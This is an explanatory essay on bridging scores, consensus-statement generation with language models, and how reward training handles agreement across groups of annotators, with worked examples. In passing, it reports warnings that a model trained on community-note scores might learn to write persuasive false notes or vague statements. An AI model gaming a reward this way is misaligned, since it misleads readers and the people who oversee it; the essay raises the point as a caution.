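Polis, a platform that informed Taiwan's national policy on ridesharing, lets participants write short comments and vote on each other's. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, describe how it scores the comments:

1. Polis collects the votes and fills in each missing vote with the comment's average.
2. It places participants on a two-dimensional map, with people who vote alike close together.
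3. It divides the people on the map into clusters.
4. For each comment, it estimates the share of each cluster that agrees and multiplies these shares.

If A(g) people in cluster g agreed with a comment and R(g) people in that cluster voted on it, the comment's score is the product, over all clusters, of

(A(g) + 1) / (R(g) + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a cluster has voted, and make little difference once many people have voted. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* presents the score as a counter to the tyranny of the majority, because even one small cluster united against a comment can keep its score low.

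Remesh, a platform that the United Nations used for peacebuilding in Libya, usually uses groups that the organisers specify, such as Israelis and Palestinians. It scores each comment by the agreement rate in the group that agrees with it least.

Suppose that a conversation has one cluster of 900 people and another of 100. Statement X has the support of 95% of the large cluster and 40% of the small one. Statement Y has the support of 70% of each. X has 895 supporters and Y has 700, but Y wins by the product, 0.49 to 0.38. (With clusters this big, the smoothing hardly matters.)

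Now suppose the software splits the large cluster into two groups of 450 because they vote differently on road tolls. In each group, 95% still support X and 70% still support Y. The product for X is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.361, and for Y it is 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.343. X now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about either statement.

This happens because every cluster counts equally in the product, whatever its size. The 900 people have half the weight when they form one of two clusters and two thirds when they form two of three, and in this example X wins once their weight exceeds about 65%. Splitting the small cluster into similar halves instead would favor Y, which would score 0.343 against 0.152 for X.

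### Who draws the groups

Other ways of combining the rates do not react to such a split, but they disagree about which statement should win.

| Score | X, two clusters | Y, two clusters | X, large cluster split | Y, large cluster split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.380 | 0.490 | 0.361 | 0.343 |
| Minimum | 0.400 | 0.700 | 0.400 | 0.700 |
| Product weighted by size | 0.871 | 0.700 | 0.871 | 0.700 |
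| Share of all people | 0.895 | 0.700 | 0.895 | 0.700 |

The weighted product raises each cluster's rate to the power of its share of the population, so for X it is 0.95^0.9 × 0.40^0.1. This gives each person the same weight regardless of how the software draws the clusters, but the small cluster loses most of its protection.

The minimum keeps that protection and is unaffected by splitting a group into similar halves, but it is very sensitive to other divisions. If the 60 people in the small cluster who reject X formed their own group, X would score 0. Y would also score 0 if its opponents formed a group.

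Y may not be the fairer choice, since it has 300 opponents, nearly three times as many as X. But a rule that counted only people would let the 900 win whenever the two clusters disagreed. Whether the small cluster deserves extra weight depends on facts the votes don't show, such as whether X affects its members more than others or whether they lose on every issue.

Whoever defines the groups therefore has much of the power over the result. With Remesh, this is usually the organiser, who can count Israelis as one group or divide them by religion. With Polis, it is partly the designer of the clustering software and partly the participants, since the clusters depend on which comments people write. The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that its score can vary significantly with the choice of groups. An organiser could reduce the danger that this choice decides the result by fixing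 the groups before seeing any votes on the statements, and by checking whether the same statement wins under other reasonable divisions.

### Testing the product against the axioms

With fixed clusters and complete votes, the product satisfies a natural form of unanimity, in that a comment scores higher than another if every cluster agrees with it at a higher rate. This can fail when votes are missing. A comment that all three voters support in each of two clusters scores 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while one that 95 of 100 voters support in each scores about 0.89. The lower score seems sensible, since three votes are weak evidence.

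The product and the minimum satisfy anonymity among groups but not among persons. Exchanging the two clusters' agreement rates would not change any score, but persons have unequal influence. One more supporter of X in the small cluster raises the product by 0.0095, about 21 times as much as one more in the large cluster.

If the organiser fixes the groups in advance, the method violates anonymity of persons, because the result can change when two people from different groups trade votes. Polis formally satisfies anonymity, because two people who trade their complete voting records also trade places on the map, but it does not give people equal weight.

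The product can even give a higher score to a statement with too few supporters in the larger group. Blair and colleagues consider a statement with 60 supporters across groups of 70 and 30 people. The minimum is highest when support is proportional to group size, with 42 supporters in the larger group and 18 in the smaller. The product is highest with 30 supporters in each, which is everyone in the smaller group but fewer than half of the larger one.

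Polis violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because of its clustering. If the clusters are fixed, a comment's score depends only on the votes on that comment. But in the example, votes on road tolls split the large cluster, which reversed the order of X and Y. If Polis kept all comments above some score, it would also violate independence of other candidates for the same reason.

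The problem also appears in real data. Blair and colleagues applied the Polis score to 2,836 French voters who marked every presidential candidate they approved of in 2007. The centrist François Bayrou came eleventh out of twelve, even though 47% of the voters approved of him, because of where the software happened to draw the clusters. Arlette Laguiller won, although she had less support overall and her supporters were more alike.

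### Averaging over many divisions

Blair and colleagues propose scoring comment x across many divisions of people and averaging the results, instead of relying on one division. Each comment y provides a division between those who agree with it and those who do not. They prove that a bridging score has this form if and only if it satisfies anonymity of persons and two further axioms. One requires that duplicating every voter changes nothing. The other requires that the score for a combined list of comments is the average of the scores for its parts, weighted by length.

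This leaves open how to score x across a single split. If a share w of the people agree with y, and x has the support of a fraction p of them and a fraction q of the others, one of their proposals is

4 × w × (1 − w) × p × q.

The average of this quantity over all comments is proportional to the total disagreement among pairs of x's supporters. A pair's disagreement is the share of comments on which they voted differently. A comment therefore scores highly if it has many supporters who agree on little else.

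The average is less fragile than a single clustering, but it still depends on the other comments. In the example, a comment that separates the large cluster from the small one gives Y the higher score, 0.18 to 0.14. A comment that splits the large cluster in half, with the small cluster siding with one half, gives X the higher score, 0.80 to 0.49. With one comment of each kind, X wins, but Y wins if people submit enough reworded versions of the comment that separates the clusters. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic comments, which again requires somebody to judge which comments those are.

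Their scores handle missing votes much better. In a public collection of Polis conversations, the median conversation contains only 15.5% of the possible votes, and those votes are not a random sample. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that the platform is more likely to show people comments that help to place them on the map, build consensus or are new. When Blair and colleagues simulated this pattern of missing votes on the French data, the average scores still ranked candidates much as they had with complete votes. With few votes, the Polis ranking tended to run in the opposite direction to the Polis ranking from complete data.

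Bridging scores might also reward vague statements, such as the principle that a chatbot should be "fair", which G1 and G3 could both accept. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four Polis datasets, using a measure of ambiguity based on language models. Ambiguous statements did not bridge significantly better in any of them. People seem to have agreed on concrete proposals at least as readily as on vague ones. However, participants usually had no reason to write vaguely, whereas training a language model to maximise the score could lead it to do so.

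### How Community Notes scores a note

On the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). No one draws any groups. Instead, an algorithm learns a viewpoint for each rater from past ratings. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give the formula at its core. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

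r(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n).

- μ is the general tendency of raters to find notes helpful.
- i(u) is how generous this user is compared with others.
- f(u) is the user's viewpoint and f(n) is the note's slant. Their product is positive if the two match and negative if they clash.
- i(n), the note intercept, is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

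The algorithm fits values to the recorded ratings, with a penalty for large values. It uses i(n) as the note's score, and X shows the note to everyone if the score is high enough. The algorithm gets no information about politics, but the viewpoints it learns mostly fall on a left-right spectrum.

X and Y from the example can serve as two notes, with μ and the users' generosity set to 0 and a viewpoint of +1 for everyone in the large cluster and −1 for everyone in the small one. X's average ratings of 0.95 in the large cluster and 0.40 in the small one then give it an intercept of 0.675 and a slant of 0.275, since 0.675 + 0.275 = 0.95 and 0.675 − 0.275 = 0.40. Y has no slant and an intercept of 0.70, so its intercept is slightly higher than X's and it wins, whatever the sizes of the clusters.

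However, the cluster sizes matter if the zero point of the scale moves. If the large cluster has a viewpoint of +0.2 and the small one −1.8, the average person is at 0. X keeps its slant of 0.275 but now has an intercept of 0.895, which is its share of supporters in the whole population, and beats Y easily. Both versions predict every rating equally well, so the choice between them depends on the penalties on large values. Learning viewpoints from data therefore moves the choice between counting groups and counting persons into the fitting procedure, where few users would think to look for it.

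The score can also violate unanimity when all the raters come from one side. Suppose moderates with a viewpoint of 0.5 rate one note 0.6 on average, and partisans with a viewpoint of 1 rate it 1.0. Both groups rate a second note 0.5. Everyone prefers the first note, but its ratings rise with the viewpoint, so the model attributes part of them to slant and predicts that a neutral reader, with a viewpoint of 0, would rate it only 0.2. Ignoring the penalties, the second note wins with 0.5. This result is deliberate, because the score estimates what people outside the sample would think.

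The method satisfies anonymity of persons, since swapping two users' complete records does not change the result. It violates independence because each user's viewpoint depends on that user's ratings of other notes.

Some projects combine these approaches. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a search for statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could agree on. The researchers kept every statement with a high enough agreement rate in all demographic groups, and added those with a high intercept and little slant in the Community Notes model.

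### Training language models on agreement across groups

Developers first used bridging scores to choose the rules for a model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers asked members of the public to propose and vote on principles in Polis. They kept the statements with the highest product scores and trained a language model to follow them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on the developer's own principles. It also argues that the process is still a kind of majority rule, because the chosen principles govern the model even when it serves people who reject them. This objection is partly right, because X can still win with 60% of the small cluster against it, although the product gives minorities more influence than a majority vote would.

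Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used bridging to write guidelines for AI assistants on medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. GPT-4 turned the points of agreement into draft clauses, which experts and the public then revised. The process took two weeks, involved more than 1,500 participants and cost about $10,000. The guidelines had strong support across demographic groups.

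In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed using the score as the reward in training, a method they named reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different kinds of users would rate a draft note, calculate the note intercept from these predictions, and reward the language model for a high value. They warned that a model might learn to write persuasive notes that are false, or converge on a bland style that offends no one. To counter blandness, they suggested also rewarding novelty.

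X has since trained a model on data of this kind. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the Grok language model trained further on what people had previously found helpful. The paper does not specify that the note intercept served as the reward. The model is part of an automated writer that also includes ordinary Grok, several filters for weak drafts, and a program that deletes notes when early ratings look poor. In June 2026, this system wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that reached helpful status, while using only 22% of the ratings. A rating of one of its notes had a 29% chance of contributing to a helpful note, compared with 17% for a rating of a note by the best human writers.

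These are strong results for the whole system, but they do not isolate the effect of the training. The filters and deletions probably account for some of the advantage. X also gives AI writers an incentive to aim for agreement even without training. It lets a writer with a net success rate of 10% submit up to 50 notes a day, and one with 20% submit up to 500.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, showed that a system can do well on this measure without any such training. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system posted 1,614 notes on X, which they compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

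Fewer of the AI notes reached helpful status (13% against 18%), apparently because they came later and collected fewer ratings. The algorithm's penalty pulls a note's intercept towards zero, and a note needs many ratings to overcome it. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored higher (0.21 against 0.18).

Other systems use predicted or actual ratings to pick or revise drafts without changing the model. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, in which a language model reads the existing notes, drafts several new ones, and submits the draft that a simulated jury of diverse raters rates highest. Contributors found Supernotes more helpful than the best human notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that Grok has drafted notes since February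 2026 and revises them in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions.

### Writing a statement for a particular group

Community Notes needs a large audience with a history of ratings. For a small group that meets once, a language model can instead read each member's opinion and write a statement that all of them might accept.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the first large system of this kind, built at DeepMind. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the UK and sorted them into 746 small groups. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, drafted 16 statements based on the group's opinions. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each draft, and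 the system chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement. The members then rated it on a seven-point scale.

More than 70% of the time, groups preferred these statements to those of a model that had only received instructions. Participants also preferred the best AI statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65% of the time, although those members had not been trying to write a consensus. About half of the questions divided the group at the start. In 40.8% of these cases, every member at least somewhat agreed with one of the AI's statements.

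The researchers also secretly withheld one or two members' opinions from the model. Those members agreed with the resulting statement 0.47 points less than the others did, but rated its quality about the same. So the model was responding to the opinions it received, not just producing pleasant text. A well-written "consensus" may therefore represent people less well if they weren't consulted, and they can't tell this from its quality.

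Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between choosing drafts by predicted average, product or minimum agreement. Perhaps the 16 drafts were too similar, or the predictions too rough, for the choice to matter. They also mention that members who write more confidently may have more influence on the statement, which is another danger for minorities.

The Habermas machine, which DeepMind researchers published in 2024, added two steps. Participants criticise the drafts, the model revises them, and a vote under the Schulze rule decides among the complete statements. A minority can therefore change the wording through its criticism, but it has no veto. If three of five people prefer one draft to every other, that draft wins even if the other two rank it last. In the car-ban example, the Schulze rule would choose a, not c. It also did worse than voting by veto in the simulations by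 Chooi and colleagues.

### Building a statement token by token

Blair and Larson (2026) argue in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* that these systems consider fairness too late, because a vote among finished drafts cannot select a fair one if the model never wrote one. They apply a fairness criterion while the model is writing.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Blair and Larson give each person a separate copy of a model, with that person's opinion in its instructions. They take a high probability from that copy as a sign that the token suits the person. To get the person's utility for a complete statement, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens.

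In their illustration, one person favours solar power and another favours nuclear power. A third model proposes continuations of the sentence "We should…", and these continuations form a branching tree.

| Statement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.19 |
| Invest in clean energy prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
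| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The diverse portfolio is best for both people, so they have no conflict. The choice is harder if the proposing model never generates that statement. "Go nuclear" then has the highest total utility, at 0.80 against 0.63 for solar. Person 1 could object that, as one of two people, they should control half of the outcome. A 50% chance of the solar statement would give them an expected utility of 0.245, even if they got nothing otherwise, while "go nuclear" gives them only 0.20.

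Blair and Larson's solution is a lottery over statements that is in the core, meaning that no coalition with a share s of the people could take a share s of the probability, distribute it over statements as it likes, and make at least one member better off and none worse off. They find such a lottery by maximising Nash welfare, here the product of everyone's average utility. For the three remaining statements, this means choosing solar about 31% of the time and nuclear about 69%. Person 1 then gets an average utility of 0.29 and person 2 gets 0.46, compared with the 0.245 and 0.30 they could secure alone.

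The guarantee has a short proof. Let U(i) be person i's average utility under the best lottery and u(i, x) that person's utility for statement x. Moving a little probability to x cannot increase the product, so the ratios u(i, x)/U(i) add up to at most n across all n people. The same bound holds for any other lottery, since a lottery is an average of statements. If a coalition of k people could do better with its share k/n, each member's ratio under the lottery the coalition prefers would be at least n/k, and at least one would be higher. Those k ratios would add up to more than n, contradicting the bound.

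The system can draw a statement from this lottery one token at a time. The probability of choosing a token is the total probability the lottery gives to statements that begin with the text so far followed by that token, divided by the total probability it gives to statements that begin with the text so far.

The guarantee applies only before the draw. If the system draws "go nuclear", person 1 gets a statement they dislike, even though the odds were fair. Computing the lottery also requires listing every candidate statement, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with statement length. Blair and Larson reduce the computation by choosing whole blocks of tokens at a time. The lottery is then in the core only relative to the statements that remain, and they prove that its Nash welfare can be arbitrarily far below the best possible.

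For groups that want a single statement, they instead search for the statement with the highest minimum utility. Looking only one token ahead tends to produce evasive text, since a vague word is often the least objectionable choice. One of their methods therefore looks four tokens ahead. Another, beam search, extends several promising partial statements at once and keeps the best four.

They tested both on three questions from the Habermas machine's data. They scored each statement by its perplexity for the person it suits least, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2.87 means this person's model gave the tokens a typical probability of 1/2.87, or about 35%.

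| Method | Average perplexity for the worst-off person |
|---|---|
| Beam search | 2.87 |
| Looking four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas machine's procedure with the same model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas machine | 15.69 |

The comparison with the best of four drafts is the most informative, because both methods used the same model and aimed at the same measure. It shows that searching during writing finds statements that sampling misses. The gap to the original Habermas machine is much harder to interpret, because an older model wrote those statements without any attempt to minimise perplexity.

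No participants rated the new statements, but Blair and Larson checked how a model's probabilities correlated with people's opinions, using 42 people who had each rated five statements about abortion. The correlation was positive and grew as the model saw more of a person's written opinion, but it remained fairly low. A statement that suits every simulated person may therefore not suit the real people. *Beyond Majority*, a thesis that uses language models to rewrite policy proposals for wider agreement, also draws cautious conclusions. A rewrite raised agreement among simulated groups, and 58.1% of survey respondents supported a rewritten proposal, but the survey did not include the original for comparison.

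Even when a statement is written token by token, a model limits what it can say. In the tests that looked four tokens ahead, the search considered only two possible tokens at each step, both proposed by the base model. If that model assigns a low probability to "diverse portfolio", neither the lottery nor the search for the highest minimum can find it, even if both people would have liked it. Blair and Larson recommend treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

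## Whether reward training respects what all groups agree on

The methods described so far apply an explicit rule to the groups' preferences. Most developers instead train a reward model on pooled comparisons, using a loss function with no term for unanimity. The model may still respect unanimity, depending mostly on how freely it can score each response.

### Free scores reproduce the Borda count

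If a reward model can give each response any score, and every annotator compares every pair of responses, the scores that minimise the Bradley–Terry loss rank the responses in the same order as the Borda count. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives a short proof.

Let p(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y, and let σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), so that the model predicts that x beats y with probability σ(r(x) − r(y)). At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

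Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) = Σ p(x, y),

where both sums run over all responses y other than x. The right side is x's Borda count divided by the number of annotators. The left side is larger for responses with higher scores, since a higher score raises the predicted chance of beating every opponent. The response with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher score.

Unanimity follows because a response x that everyone prefers to y has a higher Borda count. Anyone who prefers y to some third response also prefers x to it, so x does at least as well as y against every other response, and x wins every direct comparison with y.

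For the three groups in the car-ban example, the fitted scores are 1.53 for a, 1.53 for c, 0.79 for b and 0 for d, which can serve as the zero point because only the differences matter. Response c ranks above d, as all three groups want. But the model predicts that c beats d only 82% of the time, and it predicts the same for a against d, even though G3 disagrees with the other groups on that comparison. A developer who wanted to apply the strong Pareto rule afterwards therefore could not tell from the scores which comparisons were unanimous.

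The proof also requires complete data. Suppose G1 ranks x, y, z and G2 ranks z, x, y, so both prefer x to y. The developer collects one comparison of x with y, 100 comparisons of y with z from G1, and 100 comparisons of z with x from G2. In these data y always beats z and z always beats x, so training scores y about nine points above x, even though both groups prefer x.

Real data are rarely complete. Xiao and colleagues assume that exactly one annotator judges each pair, which they consider typical because a second opinion doubles the cost. They prove that the scores then match the recorded comparisons whenever those form a consistent ranking, and they suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice. However, one opinion per pair is little evidence of what groups agree on. In the example with G1 and G2, one comparison of each pair would produce a cycle, and all three responses would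 get the same score, even though both groups prefer x to y.

When each pair of responses has several votes, Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing them with a single majority label before training. The model then ranks each response by how many others it beats by majority, which is the Copeland rule. This preserves unanimity, but it breaks the tie between a and c in favour of a, the majority's choice.

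### When the score depends on features

In a chatbot's reward model, a language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, called features or an embedding, and a final layer computes a score from them. Because the reward model computes scores instead of storing one for each response, it can score responses that nobody has judged.

In the simplest case, a response's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and training chooses only the weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues studied this case in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), under the name linear social choice. They assumed that each voter's utility is also a weighted sum of the features, so the model could match any single voter's utility exactly. They found that the best-fitting reward can still rank one response above another when every voter prefers the second.

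The example has two types of voter, and each response has two features. The first type's utility is the sum of the two features, while the second type dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. Three responses lie at (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0), each with a near-copy. The first type ranks these three in that order from best to worst, and the second type ranks them in reverse.

Suppose the first type has twice as many members. Because the two rankings are exact opposites, the best scores for the three positions are evenly spaced, so moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) must raise the score as much as moving from (1, 1) to (2, 1). Both moves add one unit of the first feature, but only the first move also adds a unit of the second. The second feature's weight must therefore be about zero, and the first feature's weight is about 0.47.

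If the near-copy of (0, 0) is now at (−0.01, 0.02), both types prefer the copy to the original by 0.01. The model scores the copy lower than the original because the score depends only on the first feature.

### How disputes crowd out an agreed comparison

In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy explain the failure with an even smaller example. It has three responses, one voter, and weights whose squares must add up to 1. In the version below, the voter's utility is half the first feature plus the second.

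| Response | Features | Voter's utility | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| y | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| z | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.005 | −0.01 |

The voter prefers z to y, but the model ranks y above z. To rank them correctly, it would need more weight on the second feature than on the first. Even equal weights would raise the loss on the two comparisons involving x by about 0.18, while lowering the loss on the z–y comparison by only 0.005. Under the cap, the loss is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature.

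A mistake about two almost identical responses can extend to very different ones, because a linear score ranks every pair that differs in the same direction the same way, however large the difference. A new response at (−1, 1) would be as good for the voter as x, yet the model would score it at about −1, far below y. Further training on this reward would steer a chatbot away from such responses.

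With one voter and no cap, the problem goes away, because increasing the weights in the right direction brings the loss on every comparison towards zero. With several voters, disagreement can limit the weights even without a cap. If some voters prefer x to y and others prefer y to x, the loss contains both log(1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))) and log(1 + e^(r(x) − r(y))), one of which becomes large when the two scores are far apart, whichever is higher. If the disputed comparisons cover every direction in the space of features, none of the weights can grow without limit.

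Hollender and Kraiczy compare the limit to a finite budget. Comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences in features most influence how training allocates this budget. Training doesn't prioritize comparisons on which everyone agrees, so a small difference that everyone likes can be outweighed by large differences that people dispute.

They think the axiom matters most when the voters are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If reward training violates the axiom in that case, a response can earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful. With many human raters, unanimous comparisons are rare, so the axiom seldom applies.

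### Larger models and more even data

An obvious remedy is a more flexible model. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this does not guarantee unanimity as long as the flexibility has a fixed limit:

- If the score is a polynomial in the features, unanimity can fail whatever the maximum degree. Two features and three voters are enough, even if no voter dislikes either feature.
- If the score comes from a neural network with one hidden layer of at least two units, unanimity can fail whatever the width, for a suitable finite bound on the network's parameters.

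Both results cover the Bradley–Terry loss and many similar losses. The polynomial proof arranges the responses so that a simple linear score matches the best unconstrained scores, and uses enough responses that no other polynomial of the allowed degree does. It then splits one response into two near-copies. All voters agree on which copy is better, but the linear score increases toward the worse one. If the copies are close enough, the split hardly changes the fit, so the fitted score still ranks the worse copy higher.

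The number of responses in these constructions grows with the model. The polynomial example needs four responses for degree 1 and 112 for degree 10. The network example needs 27 for width 2 and about 1.5 million for width 100. Flexibility therefore helps in one sense, because a larger model needs a larger and more contrived dataset to fail. The proofs show that failures exist but don't establish how common they are. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that such failures also exist for deeper networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

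*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes another effect of richer features. It splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features that make different responses look the same, and it shrinks as the features become richer. The other comes from collective preferences that no single score can fit, and it can grow, because telling more responses apart reveals more Condorcet cycles. In the paper's tests on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total avoidable loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

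This is a weak reason to use coarse features if the aim is to respect agreement. If two responses have identical features, the model can't rank one above the other, even when all groups prefer the same one, whereas cycles arise only when groups disagree. A model with richer features also need not use the extra ones, so in principle its best possible fit is never worse.

The other remedy is to change the data. Hollender and Kraiczy describe each comparison by the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. They prove that a linear reward satisfies unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all have the same length, as long as at least two voters differ. The guarantee also covers comparisons that nobody has judged.

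With such even data, how well the model's weights fit a voter depends only on their size and their angle to the voter's weights. Suppose the model's weights misrank a direction that all voters like. One can then turn them towards that direction, without changing their size, so that they move closer to every voter's weights. This lowers the loss for every voter, so the original weights were not the best fit.

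A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before training. This step is necessary in general, because unanimity can fail when lengths vary with direction, even if the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is much harder, because embeddings often have thousands of dimensions and ordinary text presumably fills them very unevenly. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving rare directions more weight or collecting more comparisons in them, but they do not yet have a bound on how much data this would take.

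What counts as even coverage also depends on the units of the features, so doubling one feature changes it, just as listing an action twice changed the volumes in the veto core for policies. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether the space of features has any natural measure to balance against.

Evenly distributed data do not make the model follow the majority. If 51% of voters share one set of weights and 49% share another, the fitted reward lies between the two sets. Majority rule would require the model to copy the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if two voters in a hundred changed sides. The compromise seems better for a system that serves both groups.

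### A safety preference that everyone shares

Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, reach a more encouraging conclusion about users who want an agent, such as a simulated robot, to do different things but all want it to avoid the same unsafe actions. They prove that a single reward model trained on everyone's comparisons ranks every safe course of action above every unsafe one.

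Each user's utility is the sum of a personal reward for each step the agent takes, which depends on the user's goal, minus a penalty K for each unsafe step. If there are L steps and the personal rewards lie between −M and M, the total personal rewards of any two courses of action differ by at most 2LM. If K is greater than 2LM, all users therefore prefer any safe course of action to any unsafe one, and the Borda count preserves that agreement. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, for example, K must exceed 20.

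This result differs from Hollender and Kraiczy's in its last step. The Borda equivalence holds only if the model can give each course of action any score and has unlimited comparisons of all pairs. In Hollender and Kraiczy's examples, the score must be a restricted function of features. The two results are compatible, and the more restrictive setting is closer to how developers build reward models. Lin and Brown's own models add up a score for each step, so the total is a linear function of how often each kind of step occurs. Their theorem therefore does not strictly guarantee how these models behave.

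In their experiments, safe behaviour still received higher rewards than unsafe behaviour, even when one type of user supplied ten times as much data as the others. The difference that users agreed on was neither small nor rare here. The data included plenty of behaviour from agents that had learned to ignore safety, so comparisons of safe with unsafe behaviour probably strongly influenced the fitted rewards.

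For the same model, Lin and Brown prove that if one type of user supplies a large enough share of the data, the learned ranking matches that type's ranking exactly. With four options, a share above three quarters is always enough. Comparisons that all users agree on are preserved because the dominant type shares them, but where users disagree, the other types' goals have no effect on the ranking.

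This makes the reward awkward to reuse. To make a robot perform a new task safely, a developer could add the learned reward to the task's reward, but this would bring in the dominant users' goals along with the safety preference. Lin and Brown instead train a separate behaviour for each inferred type of user and let the robot switch between them to perform the new task. Every behaviour avoids unsafe actions, so any combination of them should too.

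Averaged over six simulated environments, the method's two versions had 2% and 3% as many safety violations as a robot trained only on the task, compared with 5% when the rewards were added with equal weight. The two versions also earned more task reward, reaching 92–93% of the level of a robot with access to the true safety signal, while equal weighting reached 82%. In a small test in which an agent chose between chatbot responses, the method selected no harmful ones, but its task score fell from 0.95 to 0.75.

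Much like the strong Pareto rule, the approach acts on agreement and leaves other questions undecided, and it is similarly sensitive to errors. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the users' answers at random, safety got worse while task performance hardly changed.

### Training on the strength of agreement

Developers can also use the amount of agreement directly. Pan, Yu and colleagues, in *FGD-Align*, adapt direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Let m measure how much more strongly the trained model favours response x over y than the original model did. Standard DPO minimises −log σ(m) for each comparison that x wins, which pushes m upwards even if the vote was close. Pan and colleagues minimise

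−μ log σ(m) − (1 − μ) log σ(−m),

where μ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the annotators favour x. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = μ. At μ = 0.5 the best m is 0, so training leaves the balance between x and y alone. At μ = 0.9 the best m is about 2.2.

A developer would get the same formula by keeping every annotator's vote as a separate comparison, with μ as the share of votes for x. Pan and colleagues add a more elaborate way of calculating μ. An annotator who finds x clearly better contributes 0.9, one who finds it slightly better contributes 0.7, and a tie counts as 0.5. The method reduces the influence of outliers, then gives more weight to criteria, such as helpfulness or truthfulness, on which annotators agree more.

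The paper presents its method as preserving minority views, but the method reduces the influence of outliers. With the paper's settings and four annotators, the final weighting gives the person furthest from the consensus about 7% of the influence, rather than an equal share of 25%. The strong Pareto rule, by contrast, gives a lone objector a veto.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on 200 comparisons where annotators largely agreed and 200 where they disagreed, all from the MultiPref dataset. They used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

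| Training | Agreed comparisons predicted correctly | Average distance from 50% on disputed comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5% | 8 points |
| DPO on majority labels | 79.5% | 10 points |
| SimPO, a variant of DPO, on majority labels | 89.5% | 40 points |
| Weighted by consensus | 90.0% | 8 points |

Ordinary DPO got about a fifth of the agreed comparisons wrong, so in practice training can often fail to respect what people agree on. Weighting by consensus halved these errors. SimPO did about as well as consensus weighting on the agreed comparisons (a difference of one out of 200), but it was also very confident about comparisons on which people disagreed. The main advantage of consensus weighting is therefore that the model distinguishes agreed comparisons from disputed ones.

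Discarding all disputed data seems to work badly. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate 1,761 chatbot responses to prompts about gender, with about three raters per response. The researchers then trained seven language models to be less toxic, using the same ratings but five ways of handling disagreement. Another model, GPT-4o mini, scored the toxicity of the trained models' outputs.

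| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 0.242 |
| Average rating for each response | 0.229 |
| Majority rating | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating for each response | 0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The rule requiring full agreement probably did worst largely because it had little data to train on, since raters disagreed in 85.3% of cases. It was also stricter than the usual definition of unanimity, because it counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as disagreement. Comparing averages with majority ratings is more informative, since both methods provide one rating per response. Averages worked much better, presumably because they retain some information about how divided the raters were.

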